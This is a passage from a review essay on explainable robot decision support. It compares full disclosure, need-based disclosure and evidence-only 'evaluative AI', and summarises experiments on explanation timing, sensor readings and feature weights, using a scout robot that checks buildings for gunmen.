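Their first algorithm detects when an action would surprise a person. For every action, the robot keeps a list of the actions a person would expect next. If its next action is not on the list, it explains the action and then adds it, so the same sequence won't trigger an explanation again. The second algorithm chooses the content of the explanation. It collects the conditions that led the robot to adopt its current plan and the larger plans above it, then looks ahead to the first action that will change one of them. For example, if someone asked the robot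 to put cups in the dishwasher and it drove past the cups, it would explain that the dishwasher door is closed and that it is going to open the door. Wang, Calandra and Klös ran the algorithms in software, not on a physical robot.

The list's weakness in decision support is that it records what the robot did but not why. A scout robot that explained changing its route because of fog could later make the same change because of gunfire and not explain it.

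Luebbers and colleagues weigh the benefit of an explanation against its cost. In Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), simulated drones advise a person who is hunting for treasure in a maze. The drones assume that the person still believes the last recommendation, and compare it with the new one in two ways. D is the difference in expected reward between the two plans. T measures how far the two paths differ, counting every square that lies on only one of them and giving nearby squares more weight. The value of explaining is

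V = max(αD, βT, γD + κT)

where the designer tunes the four weights. The drones explain only if V is greater than C, the cost of interrupting the person.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the old path was expected to yield six treasures and the new one nine, so D is 3, and that T is 1.5. With α and β at 1 and γ and κ at 0.5, the three terms are 3, 1.5 and 2.25, so V is 3. If V must exceed 2 to justify an interruption, the drones explain the change. If the new path were expected to yield only seven treasures, V would be 1.5 and the drones would give the new direction without explanation.

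Ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction watched recordings of the game and rated how useful an explanation would be at each point where one could appear. Explanations on every turn averaged 2.3 out of 5, those on every fourth turn 2.7, and those timed by the rule 4.2. The last two schedules both gave five explanations in 21 turns, so the rule's advantage came from its timing and not just from explaining less often. But ten expert observers are a small sample, and they weren't playing the game themselves.

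A larger experiment, with 91 players, used the same timing for every explanation and varied the content. Some players read a one-line comparison of results, such as how many treasures each path would yield on average. Others saw the changing probabilities of finding treasure on the map.

| Explanation | Compliance | Treasures found | Seconds per move | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of results | 83% | 8.9 | 1.35 | 4.05 |
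| Probabilities on the map | 73% | 7.4 | 2.06 | 5.03 |
| None | 71% | 6.3 | 1.90 | 4.87 |

The one-line comparison produced the best results, although players trusted those drones less than the ones that showed probabilities. It worked because the drones gave good advice. Luebbers and colleagues warn that players would probably have done much worse with incompetent drones, because the comparison gives people little to question. They recommend the comparison when the robot is more capable than the person, and the probabilities when the person's judgement is better. Their proposed augmented-reality display switches between the two according to the drone's confidence. A drone with a biased sensor could be confident but wrong, and the display would then show the comparison, which discourages people from checking the advice.

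### What people ask robots

A robot could wait for questions if people reliably asked for what they needed. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions that people would ask household robots. A hundred participants watched short videos of physical robots cooking, cleaning or folding clothes, and read reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. For each scenario, they wrote four questions and rated how important it was for a robot to be able to answer them. One researcher sorted the questions into 12 categories. A second researcher, working on a sample of 96, agreed with 79% of the first researcher's choices.

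The most common questions were about details of what the robot had done (21.4%), what it could do (12.6%) and how well the task had gone (10.7%). Questions related to the disclosures in dispute were less common.

| Subject | Closest questions in the dataset | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Why the robot did something | 9.8% |
| Reasons | How it decided | 5.4% |
| Data | How it knew something | 6.4% |
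| Alternatives | Why it didn't take a particular other course | 33 questions |
| Confidence | No separate count; part of a leftover group | At most 14 questions |
| Number of options considered | No category | Not reported |

Even the questions about data mostly concerned where the robot's knowledge came from, such as how it tells clean dishes from dirty ones. That is a different question from whether it learned on dishes unlike the owner's.

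How often people asked a question was a poor guide to how much they valued the answer. Questions about possible problems, such as what happens if the robot drops something, made up only 6.1% of the total but received the highest importance rating, 4.01 out of 5. Why-questions, which dominate research on explainable robots, were rated second to last, at 3.58. People with little experience of robots, who are the least likely to know how a robot fails, asked fewer questions about possible problems than experienced people did, and more about simple facts.

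These robots were doing chores rather than giving advice, and nobody had to act on an answer. People deciding whether to enter a building might well ask about confidence more often. People also seem to ask about information they notice is missing. Details of what the robot had done made up 36% of questions after written reports but 16% after videos, which already showed many of those details.

### Faults that give no reason to ask

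The main objection to need-based disclosure is still that people don't ask about a bias or a missing option they have no reason to suspect. *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025), which studied recommendations on social media, found that people wanted an explanation as soon as they saw something irrelevant or unfamiliar. When a scout robot wrongly reports that an ordinary-looking house is safe, people have no such cue to ask for an explanation.

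The rules for timing explanations have the same weakness. Wang, Calandra and Klös look for unexpected actions, but a wrong recommendation can be the one the person expected. Luebbers and colleagues compare two expectations that the drones calculate themselves. If the same faulty sensor distorts both, D and T may stay small while the advice is badly wrong.

Supporters of need-based disclosure can also reply that explanations can be layered, with a short message first and details on request. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022), a review of earlier research, concludes that most users need a basic explanation automatically and more information on demand. This approach works only if people ask for the details.

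Some users do open explanations when they are available. In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), 24 users of a tutoring program could open an explanation for each hint, and on average they did so for three-quarters of the hints, though this varied widely between users. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) reports that users less inclined to look at explanations opened more of the later pages and paid more attention overall when the program displayed the first page without waiting for a click. In a survey on mobile health apps, *What Do End-Users Really Want?* (2022), 72.8% of users preferred more detailed explanations, but stating that preference takes less effort than reading them.

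All of this evidence comes from screen-based software, and a student reading a hint has more time than someone outside a building that may hold gunmen. Even if people opened the second layer as often as the tutoring program's students did, they would miss a warning there a quarter of the time. The first message should therefore include any known limitation that could reverse the decision. The scout robot might report a 5% chance of danger and add that nobody has tested its camera in buildings this dark. The person then has a reason to ask for the error rates, or to put the gear on without asking.

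## The case for offering options without a recommendation

Full disclosure and need-based disclosure both keep the robot's recommendation but differ on what should accompany it. Supporters of the third view want the robot to offer options without a recommendation. They argue that someone who has just read "safe" starts looking for reasons the building is safe, and may never ask what the sensors would have detected if it were unsafe.

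In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues for evaluative AI, in which the machine supplies evidence for and against each hypothesis and the person draws the conclusion. Miller illustrates this with two imaginary friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it, even when unsure. Most decision aids work this way. Evaluative AI works like the other friend, Prudence, who asks what you are planning and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise, but hardly ever offers an opinion.

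Miller's main complaint is that people fixate on a recommendation and stop considering other answers. An explanation does little to prevent this, because it gives reasons for the recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls the usual approach "recommend and defend". Even a contrastive explanation covers only why the robot chose A over B, so a person who suspects that B is right learns nothing in its favour.

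Miller doesn't want people to suspend judgement, though. Experts often form a hunch quickly and then test it. He cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind did little better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. An evaluative aid should make it easier to look for that evidence, and should let the person control which hypotheses to test.

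### What the robot says and what it withholds

Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights the three reasonably likely diagnoses out of seven. When the doctor selects one, such as basal cell carcinoma, the tool shows that bleeding and scarring support it while itchiness and an asymmetric shape count against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool that extracts such evidence from images of skin lesions, which is close to what a robot with a camera would need.

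Miller suggests highlighting the hypotheses whose probability is within a certain distance of the highest, and perhaps withholding the probabilities themselves. If the doctor saw them, she might fixate on the largest.

The scout robot could follow the same pattern. Suppose its chemical detector found nothing, its camera detected nobody, and its microphone picked up a faint sound that may be a voice. The robot estimates a 22% chance of danger. Both messages below are invented.

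| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Recommendation with explanation | The doctor's office is safe. I am 78% confident, because the chemical detector found nothing and the camera saw nobody. |
| Evidence for each hypothesis | The office may be empty or may hold gunmen. The camera saw nobody, which suggests that it is empty, but the camera misses gunmen 30% of the time. The microphone picked up what may be a voice, which suggests gunmen. |

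The second message leaves out the verdict and the 78%. It includes the possible voice, which an explanation written to justify "safe" can easily omit. It doesn't mention chemicals, because the robot rated them too unlikely to list.

At this door, gear is worth using if the chance of danger is above 6.7%. If the robot withholds the probability and says only that the evidence is mixed, a person can't tell whether the chance is 5% or 22%, and so can't tell whether to use the gear. The robot could avoid this by stating the 22% and still recommending nothing. Miller also lists this design but warns about fixation.

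Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a formula to measure how strongly a reading supports a hypothesis:

weight of evidence = log [P(reading | hypothesis true) ÷ P(reading | hypothesis false)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. The scout robot has a 30% miss rate and no false alarms, so a clear image has a weight of ln(1/0.30) = 1.20 in favour of "empty".

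The weight does not include how common gunmen are. To get from a weight of 1.20 to the 95% chance that the building is safe, the robot must add the log of the starting odds, ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. In a town where half the buildings held gunmen, the same image would have the same weight, but the chance of safety would be only 77%. A robot that shows evidence without probabilities should at least state how often it expects to find danger.

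### Experiments with evidence for every hypothesis

All the experiments below tested screen-based aids, not robots. Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw only that evidence, without being told which price it supported. A third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction. The Brier score measures the gap between people's stated probabilities and the truth, so lower is better.

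| What people saw | Brier score | Minutes to finish | Agreed with wrong predictions | Disagreed with correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 0.29 | 17.9 | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence for an unnamed prediction | 0.30 | 18.6 | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for all three prices | 0.27 | 18.1 | 53% | 24% |

The evaluative group made the best judgements and took no longer than the other groups. In a second experiment, 95 people explained their answers in writing, and those with evidence for every price used it more than the others did. Several noticed that two prices had similar support, which a single prediction would have hidden.

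However, the model was wrong about half of the houses, so there were many bad predictions to avoid. Showing evidence for every price instead of a prediction reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points and increased disagreement with correct ones by 6.6 points. If these effects were the same elsewhere and both mistakes were equally harmful, the change would do more good than harm only when the model was wrong more than about 24% of the time.

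*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested evaluative AI with a more accurate model and found no benefit. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. The strangers came from a pool of 20 people, and the model was right about 15 of them. Participants in the evaluative group could click to see the evidence for and against. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.230, barely better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. People who saw only the model's estimate scored 0.173, and people with no help scored 0.200. These differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that evaluative AI made people's estimates worse. The evaluative group also took about 52 seconds per person, compared with 41 for those who saw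 only the estimate.

Participants were also asked how they had decided. Those without help mentioned an average of 3.1 of the stranger's characteristics, and those in the evaluative group only 1.6. Apparently, people still relied on the machine for some of their thinking even when it gave no recommendation.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for an effect that accuracy scores would miss. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some people got a recommendation, which was right 70% of the time, and others explored the evidence without one. Accuracy was about the same, but people without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people with a bare recommendation.

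The groups differed in how much evidence they required before they answered yes. Benk and Miller measured this with the criterion from signal detection theory:

c = −½ [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

Here Z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A higher c means a person demands more evidence. All three versions with a recommendation lowered c, by 0.19 to 0.34, whereas the version that only let people explore the evidence left c close to its value for people with no aid. Knowing more about the task helped people detect themes but did not prevent the drop in c.

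Benk and Miller regard this as a hidden bias. Whether it does harm depends on the starting point and on how serious each mistake is. In their statistical model the baseline was 1.16, so even after the largest drop people were still more likely to miss a theme than to imagine one. At the scout robot's building, someone who needs less evidence to believe in danger loses a minute putting on unnecessary gear, but someone who needs less to believe in safety may be injured.

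### Deciding before seeing the advice

A designer can also keep the recommendation but delay it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied cognitive forcing, an idea from psychology, to AI advice by designing interfaces that make people think before they can accept an answer. In one version, participants made their own decision, then saw the advice and could change their minds. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in a third, they had to click to see it.

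The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people in the forcing groups followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the advice and explanation immediately. Overall, though, the forcing groups found the right ingredient about as often (57%) as people who saw the advice immediately (56%). Since forcing helped so much when the AI was wrong, this implies that people did about five points worse with forcing when the AI was right.

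Forcing didn't remove the influence of bad advice either. On the questions the AI got wrong, people chose the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing and 8% with immediate advice, but 49% with no AI.

A later experiment produced a similar delay almost by accident. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 clinicians about two minutes per case to decide whether a simulated injured child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. A display organised the findings as they arrived. In half of the cases it also gave recommendations at the end, of which 75% were correct. By then many clinicians had already decided, and in about a third of these decisions they had moved on before the recommendation appeared. Of the 71 wrong recommendations that appeared in time, only two were followed by a switch from a right answer to a wrong one. One emergency physician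 said that advice they disagreed with was useful even when it was wrong, because it made them stop and think.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with both information and recommendations as with no aid. With information alone, they were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. The direct comparison between information alone and information with recommendations was also inconclusive, so the experiment supports adding a late recommendation but doesn't show that information alone is worse.

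### The burden, the clock and the hidden recommendation

Critics object that an evaluative robot leaves the hardest work to the person. *Taxonomy of A Decision Support System for Adaptive Experimental Design* (2022), a paper on robots that collect scientific data in the field, makes the same point about aids that supply only information. Miller accepts that people may dislike the extra effort and ignore the evidence, as they often ignore explanations.

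Results so far are mixed. In Kornowicz's experiment, 63% of the evaluative group opened the evidence for every stranger. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that 64% of the 208 people in a fact-checking task opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three people opened neither. These participants also saw an AI prediction, and they still followed it in about 36% of the cases where it was wrong.

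The machine can reduce the work by organising evidence instead of judging it. In *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, Quan and Chin (2026) tested a chatbot that summarised people's own notes as they compared two options. In two experiments with 54 people each, participants decided more accurately and felt more confident with the summaries than without them. Neither experiment included a group that received recommendations, so the results don't show whether the summaries are better than advice.

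Urgency is a harder problem. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), 316 people solved puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. Under time pressure, those who saw the AI's advice first were faster than those who had to decide first, but relied on it too much. People in a hurry therefore have the most to gain from a recommendation but are the least able to check it. Miller concedes that Bluster can be the better friend when time is short or little is at stake.

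The most serious objection is that a robot can't present evidence neutrally. For one house in the experiment by Le and colleagues, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Every participant chose medium, but the true price was high, so the evidence misled them just as a wrong recommendation would have. The scout robot's camera could mislead people in the same way. If it actually misses gunmen 60% of the time, an image showing no gunman should have a weight of 0.51, but the robot would show 1.20.

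The choice of hypotheses can also steer people. Suppose the robot lists every hypothesis within 80 percentage points of the most likely one. If the chance of danger is 9.6%, the chance of safety is 90.4%, so the robot mentions only "safe", even though the person should wear the gear. The designer could set the cut-off at a 6.7% chance of danger instead, but choosing that figure requires a judgement about how many seconds an injury is worth.

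Supporters can reply that an evaluative robot is more useful to a person who disagrees with it. The formula from Le and colleagues lets the decision maker adjust the weight of each piece of evidence, so a doctor could ignore dense hair in an image of a skin lesion. At a dark building, the person could set the camera's weight to zero and see what the other sensors indicate, though she would still have to know that darkness affects the camera.

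### Where this suits a robot

Miller recommends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions when the person is accountable and has time to explore. It could suit a robot that checks medicines. If a patient becomes confused, a pharmacist could examine the evidence for a drug interaction, a wrong dose and a new infection, and add what the family has told her. A scientist deciding where a field robot should sample next is similarly free to explore. Evaluative AI is less suited to sorting hundreds of routine prescriptions, because small delays add up.

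The robot's reliability also matters. The following estimates assume that people at the scout robot's building would respond as participants did in the house-price experiment, and that the time lost to gear and injuries is the same as before. If 5% of the robot's "safe" reports were wrong, replacing the reports with evidence would save about 5 seconds per building. If three in eight were wrong, it would save about 62 seconds. Weighing the evidence took people 20 seconds longer in Benk and Miller's puzzles, so the change would be worthwhile only for the less reliable robot.

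Miller also describes a compromise in which the machine lets the person choose and intervenes only if it strongly disagrees. The scout robot would present its evidence and wait. If the person started to go in without gear when the chance of danger was 22%, it would tell her to stop and put the gear on. But a robot with a faulty camera could stay silent when she needed the warning.

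## Does naming the variables help people catch errors?

Supporters of full disclosure expect a decision maker to reject more wrong advice once she knows the variables behind it, but supporters of need-based disclosure expect most of those variables to hinder her. An evaluative robot gives her little besides the variables. Naming the variables can mean four disclosures, each of which could expose a different kind of error. The messages in this table are invented.

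| Disclosure | What the scout robot might report | Error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| List of variables | "I use a chemical detector, a camera and a microphone." | The advice depends on a sensor that the person knows is broken |
| Current values | "The camera saw nobody. The microphone picked up a suspicious conversation." | One reading contradicts the verdict |
| What the robot did not measure | "I did not scan the cellar." | The verdict covers less than it seems to |
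| Feature weights (how much each variable counts in the model's output) | "The camera counts twice as much as the microphone." | The advice rests mainly on one doubtful reading |

### A scout robot with a faulty camera

The most direct evidence on current values comes from the trust calibration experiment with the simulated scout robot. Wang and colleagues recruited 160 people online and analysed results from 140. Each person worked with one version of the robot through three missions of eight buildings, and learned on entering each building whether the robot had been right. Some versions had fully working sensors and were always correct. The others had a working chemical detector and microphone, but their camera failed to detect gunmen, so they sometimes called a dangerous building safe. The robot gave its verdict alone, with the readings from all three sensors, or with a confidence figure.

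| Robot and message | Correct decisions | Compliance | Missions completed | Trust (1 to 7) | Felt understanding (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty camera, verdict only | 71.9% | 74.2% | 52.2% | 4.31 | 3.66 |
| Faulty camera, readings | 87.0% | 81.5% | 93.7% | 6.07 | 5.71 |
| Faulty camera, confidence | 91.9% | 84.6% | 97.1% | 6.15 | 5.51 |
| Sound camera, verdict only | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% | 6.39 | 5.82 |
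| Sound camera, readings | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% | 6.57 | 6.27 |
| Sound camera, confidence | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% | 6.18 | 5.53 |

Both kinds of explanation significantly improved every result except compliance when the robot was faulty. They made no significant difference when the robot never erred, and Wang and colleagues suggest this is because people had no need to study its explanations.

These averages also allow a rough estimate of how often people caught the faulty robot's errors. The person at the door has only two choices, so rejecting a wrong report always leads to the right decision. Correct decisions and compliance therefore differ only where the robot is wrong. If e is the share of reports that are wrong, then

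share of wrong reports rejected = ½ + (correct decisions − compliance) ÷ 2e

Wang and colleagues give the error rate as 16.7%. Assuming that rate, people who got only the verdict rejected about 43% of the wrong reports, compared with 67% for those who also got the readings and 72% for those who got a confidence figure. These estimates are rough because injured teams had to start again and encountered some buildings more than once.

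Explanations also made people more willing to accept correct reports. Calculated the same way, acceptance rose from about 78% with the verdict alone to 91% with readings and 96% with confidence. Since most reports were correct, this greater acceptance accounted for about three-quarters of the gain in correct decisions. People used the readings to confirm good advice at least as much as to catch bad advice. Catching errors still mattered more than the number caught suggests, because a single injury sent the team back to the beginning.

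The sensor readings exposed errors because they could conflict. If the camera detected nobody but the microphone picked up an unfriendly conversation, the person had a reason to put on the gear despite the robot's verdict. The confidence figure gave much of the same information, since the robot's confidence fell when its sensor readings conflicted. A person could learn to ignore reports with confidence below, say, 75%.

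However, a confidence figure can't show which sensor has failed. Only the readings pointed to the camera, which matters to whoever repairs the robot or decides whether to use it in the next town. People who saw the confidence figure still felt they understood how the robot made decisions, almost as much as those who saw the readings did. The experiment didn't test whether either group could name the faulty sensor.

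The study also does not show that readings and confidence work equally well. The difference between 87.0% and 91.9% was not statistically significant, but only 18 people worked with the faulty robot that gave readings and 19 with the one that gave its confidence.

Explanations raised trust in a faulty robot by almost two points, and a further analysis suggests this was because people trusted the robot more when they could tell its good advice from its bad. Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, studied 105 people and found the highest trust among those who ignored a wrong recommendation and then followed the next, correct one. By the third mission, trust correlated more strongly with making correct decisions (0.54) than with following the robot (0.28).

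Their own success may also have affected their ratings. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) compared people who had received the same advice from the same version of the robot. Those who made more correct choices rated the robot higher on benevolence and integrity.

### Why two readings were no better than none

The researchers had first tried a version that reported only two readings, from the chemical detector and the camera. With the faulty robot, people who got these readings made the correct decision 74.0% of the time, hardly more often than people who got only the verdict (71.9%). They completed fewer of their missions than the verdict-only group (43.0% compared with 52.2%) and trusted the robot no more. By the estimate above, people who got the two readings rejected about 41% of the wrong reports.

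Someone who doubted the camera still couldn't tell whether the building was free of gunmen, because the chemical detector gave no information about them. The researchers therefore added the microphone to the report as a second source of evidence about gunmen, and correct decisions rose to 87.0%. They removed the phrases about danger and delay at the same time, so the experiment doesn't isolate the microphone's effect.

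Still, the comparison suggests a useful test for any list of readings, which is whether more than one of them bears on the same question. For example, a robot that checks medicines might report that it read "5 mg" on a label. If it misread the label, that report only repeats the mistake. The person has a much better chance of catching it if the robot also reports the colour and shape of the tablets.

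Gurney and colleagues summarise a later experiment with 45 locations and a simulated robot that learned from its mistakes. Some people received the readings behind each verdict, some also received an explanation after each result of how the robot had updated its model, and some received neither. People who received both made significantly more correct decisions than either of the other groups. The robot sometimes warned that it would give the same recommendation if it got the same readings again. A person who has just seen that recommendation fail can use the warning to predict the next error, which the readings alone don't allow.

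The extra explanation also increased compliance, mainly with advice to leave the gear off. This robot sometimes misses gunmen, and following that advice is fatal when it does. The higher score for correct decisions is therefore more reassuring than the increase in compliance.

### When a care robot contradicts its user's memory

A robot can also disclose where a value came from. In *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025), 176 people watched videos of a physical Furhat robot acting as a family's health assistant. The robot tells a user that it is 4 PM and time to take medication, but the user remembers the time as 5 PM. In the less transparent version, the robot doesn't clarify the time, while in the other it explains the discrepancy from its records, which mention an iPad and the family's shared account. Participants imagined themselves as the user and chose when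 to take the medication.

Transparency changed whom participants blamed. With the less transparent robot, 50% thought the most likely explanation was a user mistake, such as misremembering the time, and about 5% thought somebody else had changed the information. With the more transparent robot, 22% blamed the user and 35% suspected somebody else.

The effect on their choices was less clear. Among those who chose one of the two times, 68% followed the robot. The share was 63% for the more transparent robot and 73% for the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Their choices varied with how they explained the conflict. Of the people who blamed the user, 87% took the medication at the robot's time, compared with 34% of those who thought somebody had changed the information. A robot's records may therefore help people catch a wrong entry by giving them a possible explanation other than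 their own faulty memory, but this experiment was too small to establish that.

Wang and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that people tend to overtrust robots. But the scenario doesn't specify which time is right, so following the robot was not necessarily a mistake. A relative could have entered a doctor's new instructions through the shared account, in which case 4 PM would be correct. The participants also weren't relying on a memory of their own, and they might have defended a real one more firmly.

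### Showing how much each variable counts

The evidence on feature weights comes from screen-based aids. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on apartment prices with 3,800 participants. Everyone who had the model's help saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area for some people, and all eight variables for others. Some people saw its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others did not.

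In the first experiment, people guessed what price a model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the weights of the two-variable model guessed its predictions best. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who used an eight-variable model whose workings were hidden. On average, people would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's prices.

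The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a large mistake. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. The model priced both too high because it didn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights corrected the model's price less than those who couldn't. The two-bathroom apartment was real and had a known sale price. People who could see the weights made worse estimates of that price than people whose model had hidden weights, and both groups did worse than people who had no model.

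Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with prices closer to the national median and got similar results. In a third experiment, they asked people to estimate all the prices before learning about the model. Showing people the model's weights then no longer affected how well they corrected its mistakes.

One possible explanation was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind, because people who could predict the model well had just written down a price near its mistaken one. The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, but people who saw the weights still corrected the mistaken price less, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. Some people in that experiment also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the price more, and the harm from seeing the weights essentially disappeared.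 This supports the explanation that the weights distracted people from how unusual the apartment was.

These results are consistent with those from the scout robot. A sensor reading changes from building to building, so it can show that something is wrong with a particular report. The weights were the same for every apartment, so they gave no sign that one apartment was strange. Everyone could already see how many bedrooms and bathrooms it had, but people who saw the weights needed a reason to consider those two facts together.

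The warning fits need-based disclosure well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose training a separate model to detect unusual cases, and hiding the weights until the user asks for them. A robot could then warn people about a type of building that was rare in its data. It would have more trouble warning them about a camera that fails in an ordinary-looking building, because nothing about the input would seem unusual.

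The researchers designed the odd apartments by looking at the model's large weight on bathrooms and working out where it would cause errors. A technician could check the weights in a robot's model the same way before anyone relies on it, though the experiments didn't test this use on participants.

The four experiments used one kind of model and apartments from a single neighbourhood, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), 280 people predicted demand for bicycles with the help of a screen-based model. The average error was 108.8 for people with a transparent model and 115.9 for those with an opaque one. Individual results varied so widely that a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. An average over all predictions also can't show whether people caught the model's largest mistakes.

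### Acting on a chart of weights

People can also pay attention to weights and still use them badly. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) showed 100 people a bar chart of the weights in an imaginary admissions model and asked them to advise a relative on how to divide ten hours among parts of an application, such as a résumé and a cover letter. Each hour spent on a part raised its score by 5 points at first, 2.5 after four hours, and 1 after eight.

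| Weights in the chart | People who found a best plan |
|---|---|
| Two similar weights | 21 of 27 |
| Four similar weights | 14 of 25 |
| Two unequal weights | 5 of 24 |
| Four unequal weights | 1 of 24 |

With four unequal weights, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the interview. On average, people spent about four hours less. Eighteen of the 24 people spent time on the least important part, a LinkedIn profile, where every hour was wasted.

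Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that people tend to treat large weights as smaller than they are and small ones as larger. But people had to combine the weights with gains that shrank over time, and some may have got the arithmetic wrong. Others may simply have preferred to put some effort into everything, as Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge. People did better when the weights were similar, but that doesn't rule out this preference, because spreading the hours is a good plan in that case. The experiment shows that a simple, accurate chart doesn't guarantee good decisions. But nobody had to accept or reject advice, so it doesn't show whether the chart would help people notice a robot's errors.

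### Why a feature weight is not a cause

A weight describes how the model's output changes with a reading. People can easily confuse this with what makes a building dangerous. Suppose a robot has two cameras side by side, and each reports 1 if it sees a person and 0 if it doesn't. The cameras gave the same reading in every training example. The robot learns to add 0.6 to its danger score when both cameras report a person, but the data don't determine how to divide that 0.6 between them.

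| Weight on left camera | Weight on right camera | Score if both see a person | Score if only the right camera does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

All three models produce the same advice when the cameras agree. Someone who saw the weights in the top row might wrongly conclude that the right camera is useless, and someone who saw the bottom row might wrongly conclude that a person on the right camera makes the building safer. Covering the left camera while a gunman stands in view of both would lower the score in all three models without making the building any safer.

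Real models can have the same problem. The eight-variable apartment model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight because that total is correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that people may have found this confusing or mistaken it for an error. They could then reject a sound prediction because one of the model's weights looked wrong.

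The weights do show how far the score would move if a reading were wrong. If mud covers the left lens while a gunman stands in view, the top model's score falls from 0.6 to 0, but the middle one's falls only to 0.3. A person who knows about the mud could use this to judge how much the fault matters. She would find "If the left camera is wrong, so is my advice" more useful than "left camera: 0.6", and she would be much less likely to mistake it for a claim about causes.

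Correlated sensors can mislead people even when the robot shows no weights. Suppose 30% of a town's buildings hold gunmen, and a robot has two cameras that each miss them 30% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the cameras fail independently, two images showing nobody reduce the chance of gunmen to 3.7%, below the 6.7% at which gear is worth using. If the cameras always fail together, because the same darkness affects both, the second image adds nothing and the chance is 11.4%. The robot would report in both cases that neither camera saw anybody, so the person would also need to know whether the cameras fail independently to decide whether to put on the gear.

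### What would settle the question

None of these experiments gave the four disclosures to separate groups. A better test would use a physical robot and give one group only its verdict. Four other groups would each receive the verdict and one disclosure: the list of variables, the current readings, a statement of what the robot didn't measure, or the feature weights. The statement of what the robot didn't measure most needs testing, because the closest evidence here is the warning about unusual apartments, which concerned facts people could already see.

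The robot's faults should also vary, so that in some buildings a second sensor contradicts the faulty one and in others no reading reveals the problem. If showing readings helps people only in the first kind of building, the robot could report conflicts between its sensors and give the other readings only when asked. If stating what it didn't measure helps people in the second kind, the robot should include that statement in its first message even when every reading looks normal.

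The researchers would have to record separately how often people reject wrong advice and how often they accept correct advice, and ask which part of the robot people think has failed. They would also need many more participants. If readings lead people to reject 67% of wrong reports and confidence leads them to reject 72%, a study that showed each person one wrong report would need about 1,100 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Showing each person several wrong reports would reduce that number, but if the robot errs too often, people will check it more closely than they would a robot that is usually right.

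## Can people correct for a bias they are told about?

A decision maker can see for herself when two of a robot's sensors disagree. A bias in the robot's training data is harder to correct for, because when she decides, she can't see what the robot learned from. Supporters of full disclosure want the robot to warn her anyway. But a warning helps only if it leads her to a better decision, and supporters of need-based disclosure can object that "my data may be biased" would seldom change her choice.

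### Four kinds of data bias

How much she can do about a bias depends on its kind. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of bias | Robot example | What the person would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative training data | A rescue robot learned mainly from images of adults and often misses children | How often it misses children and how often adults |
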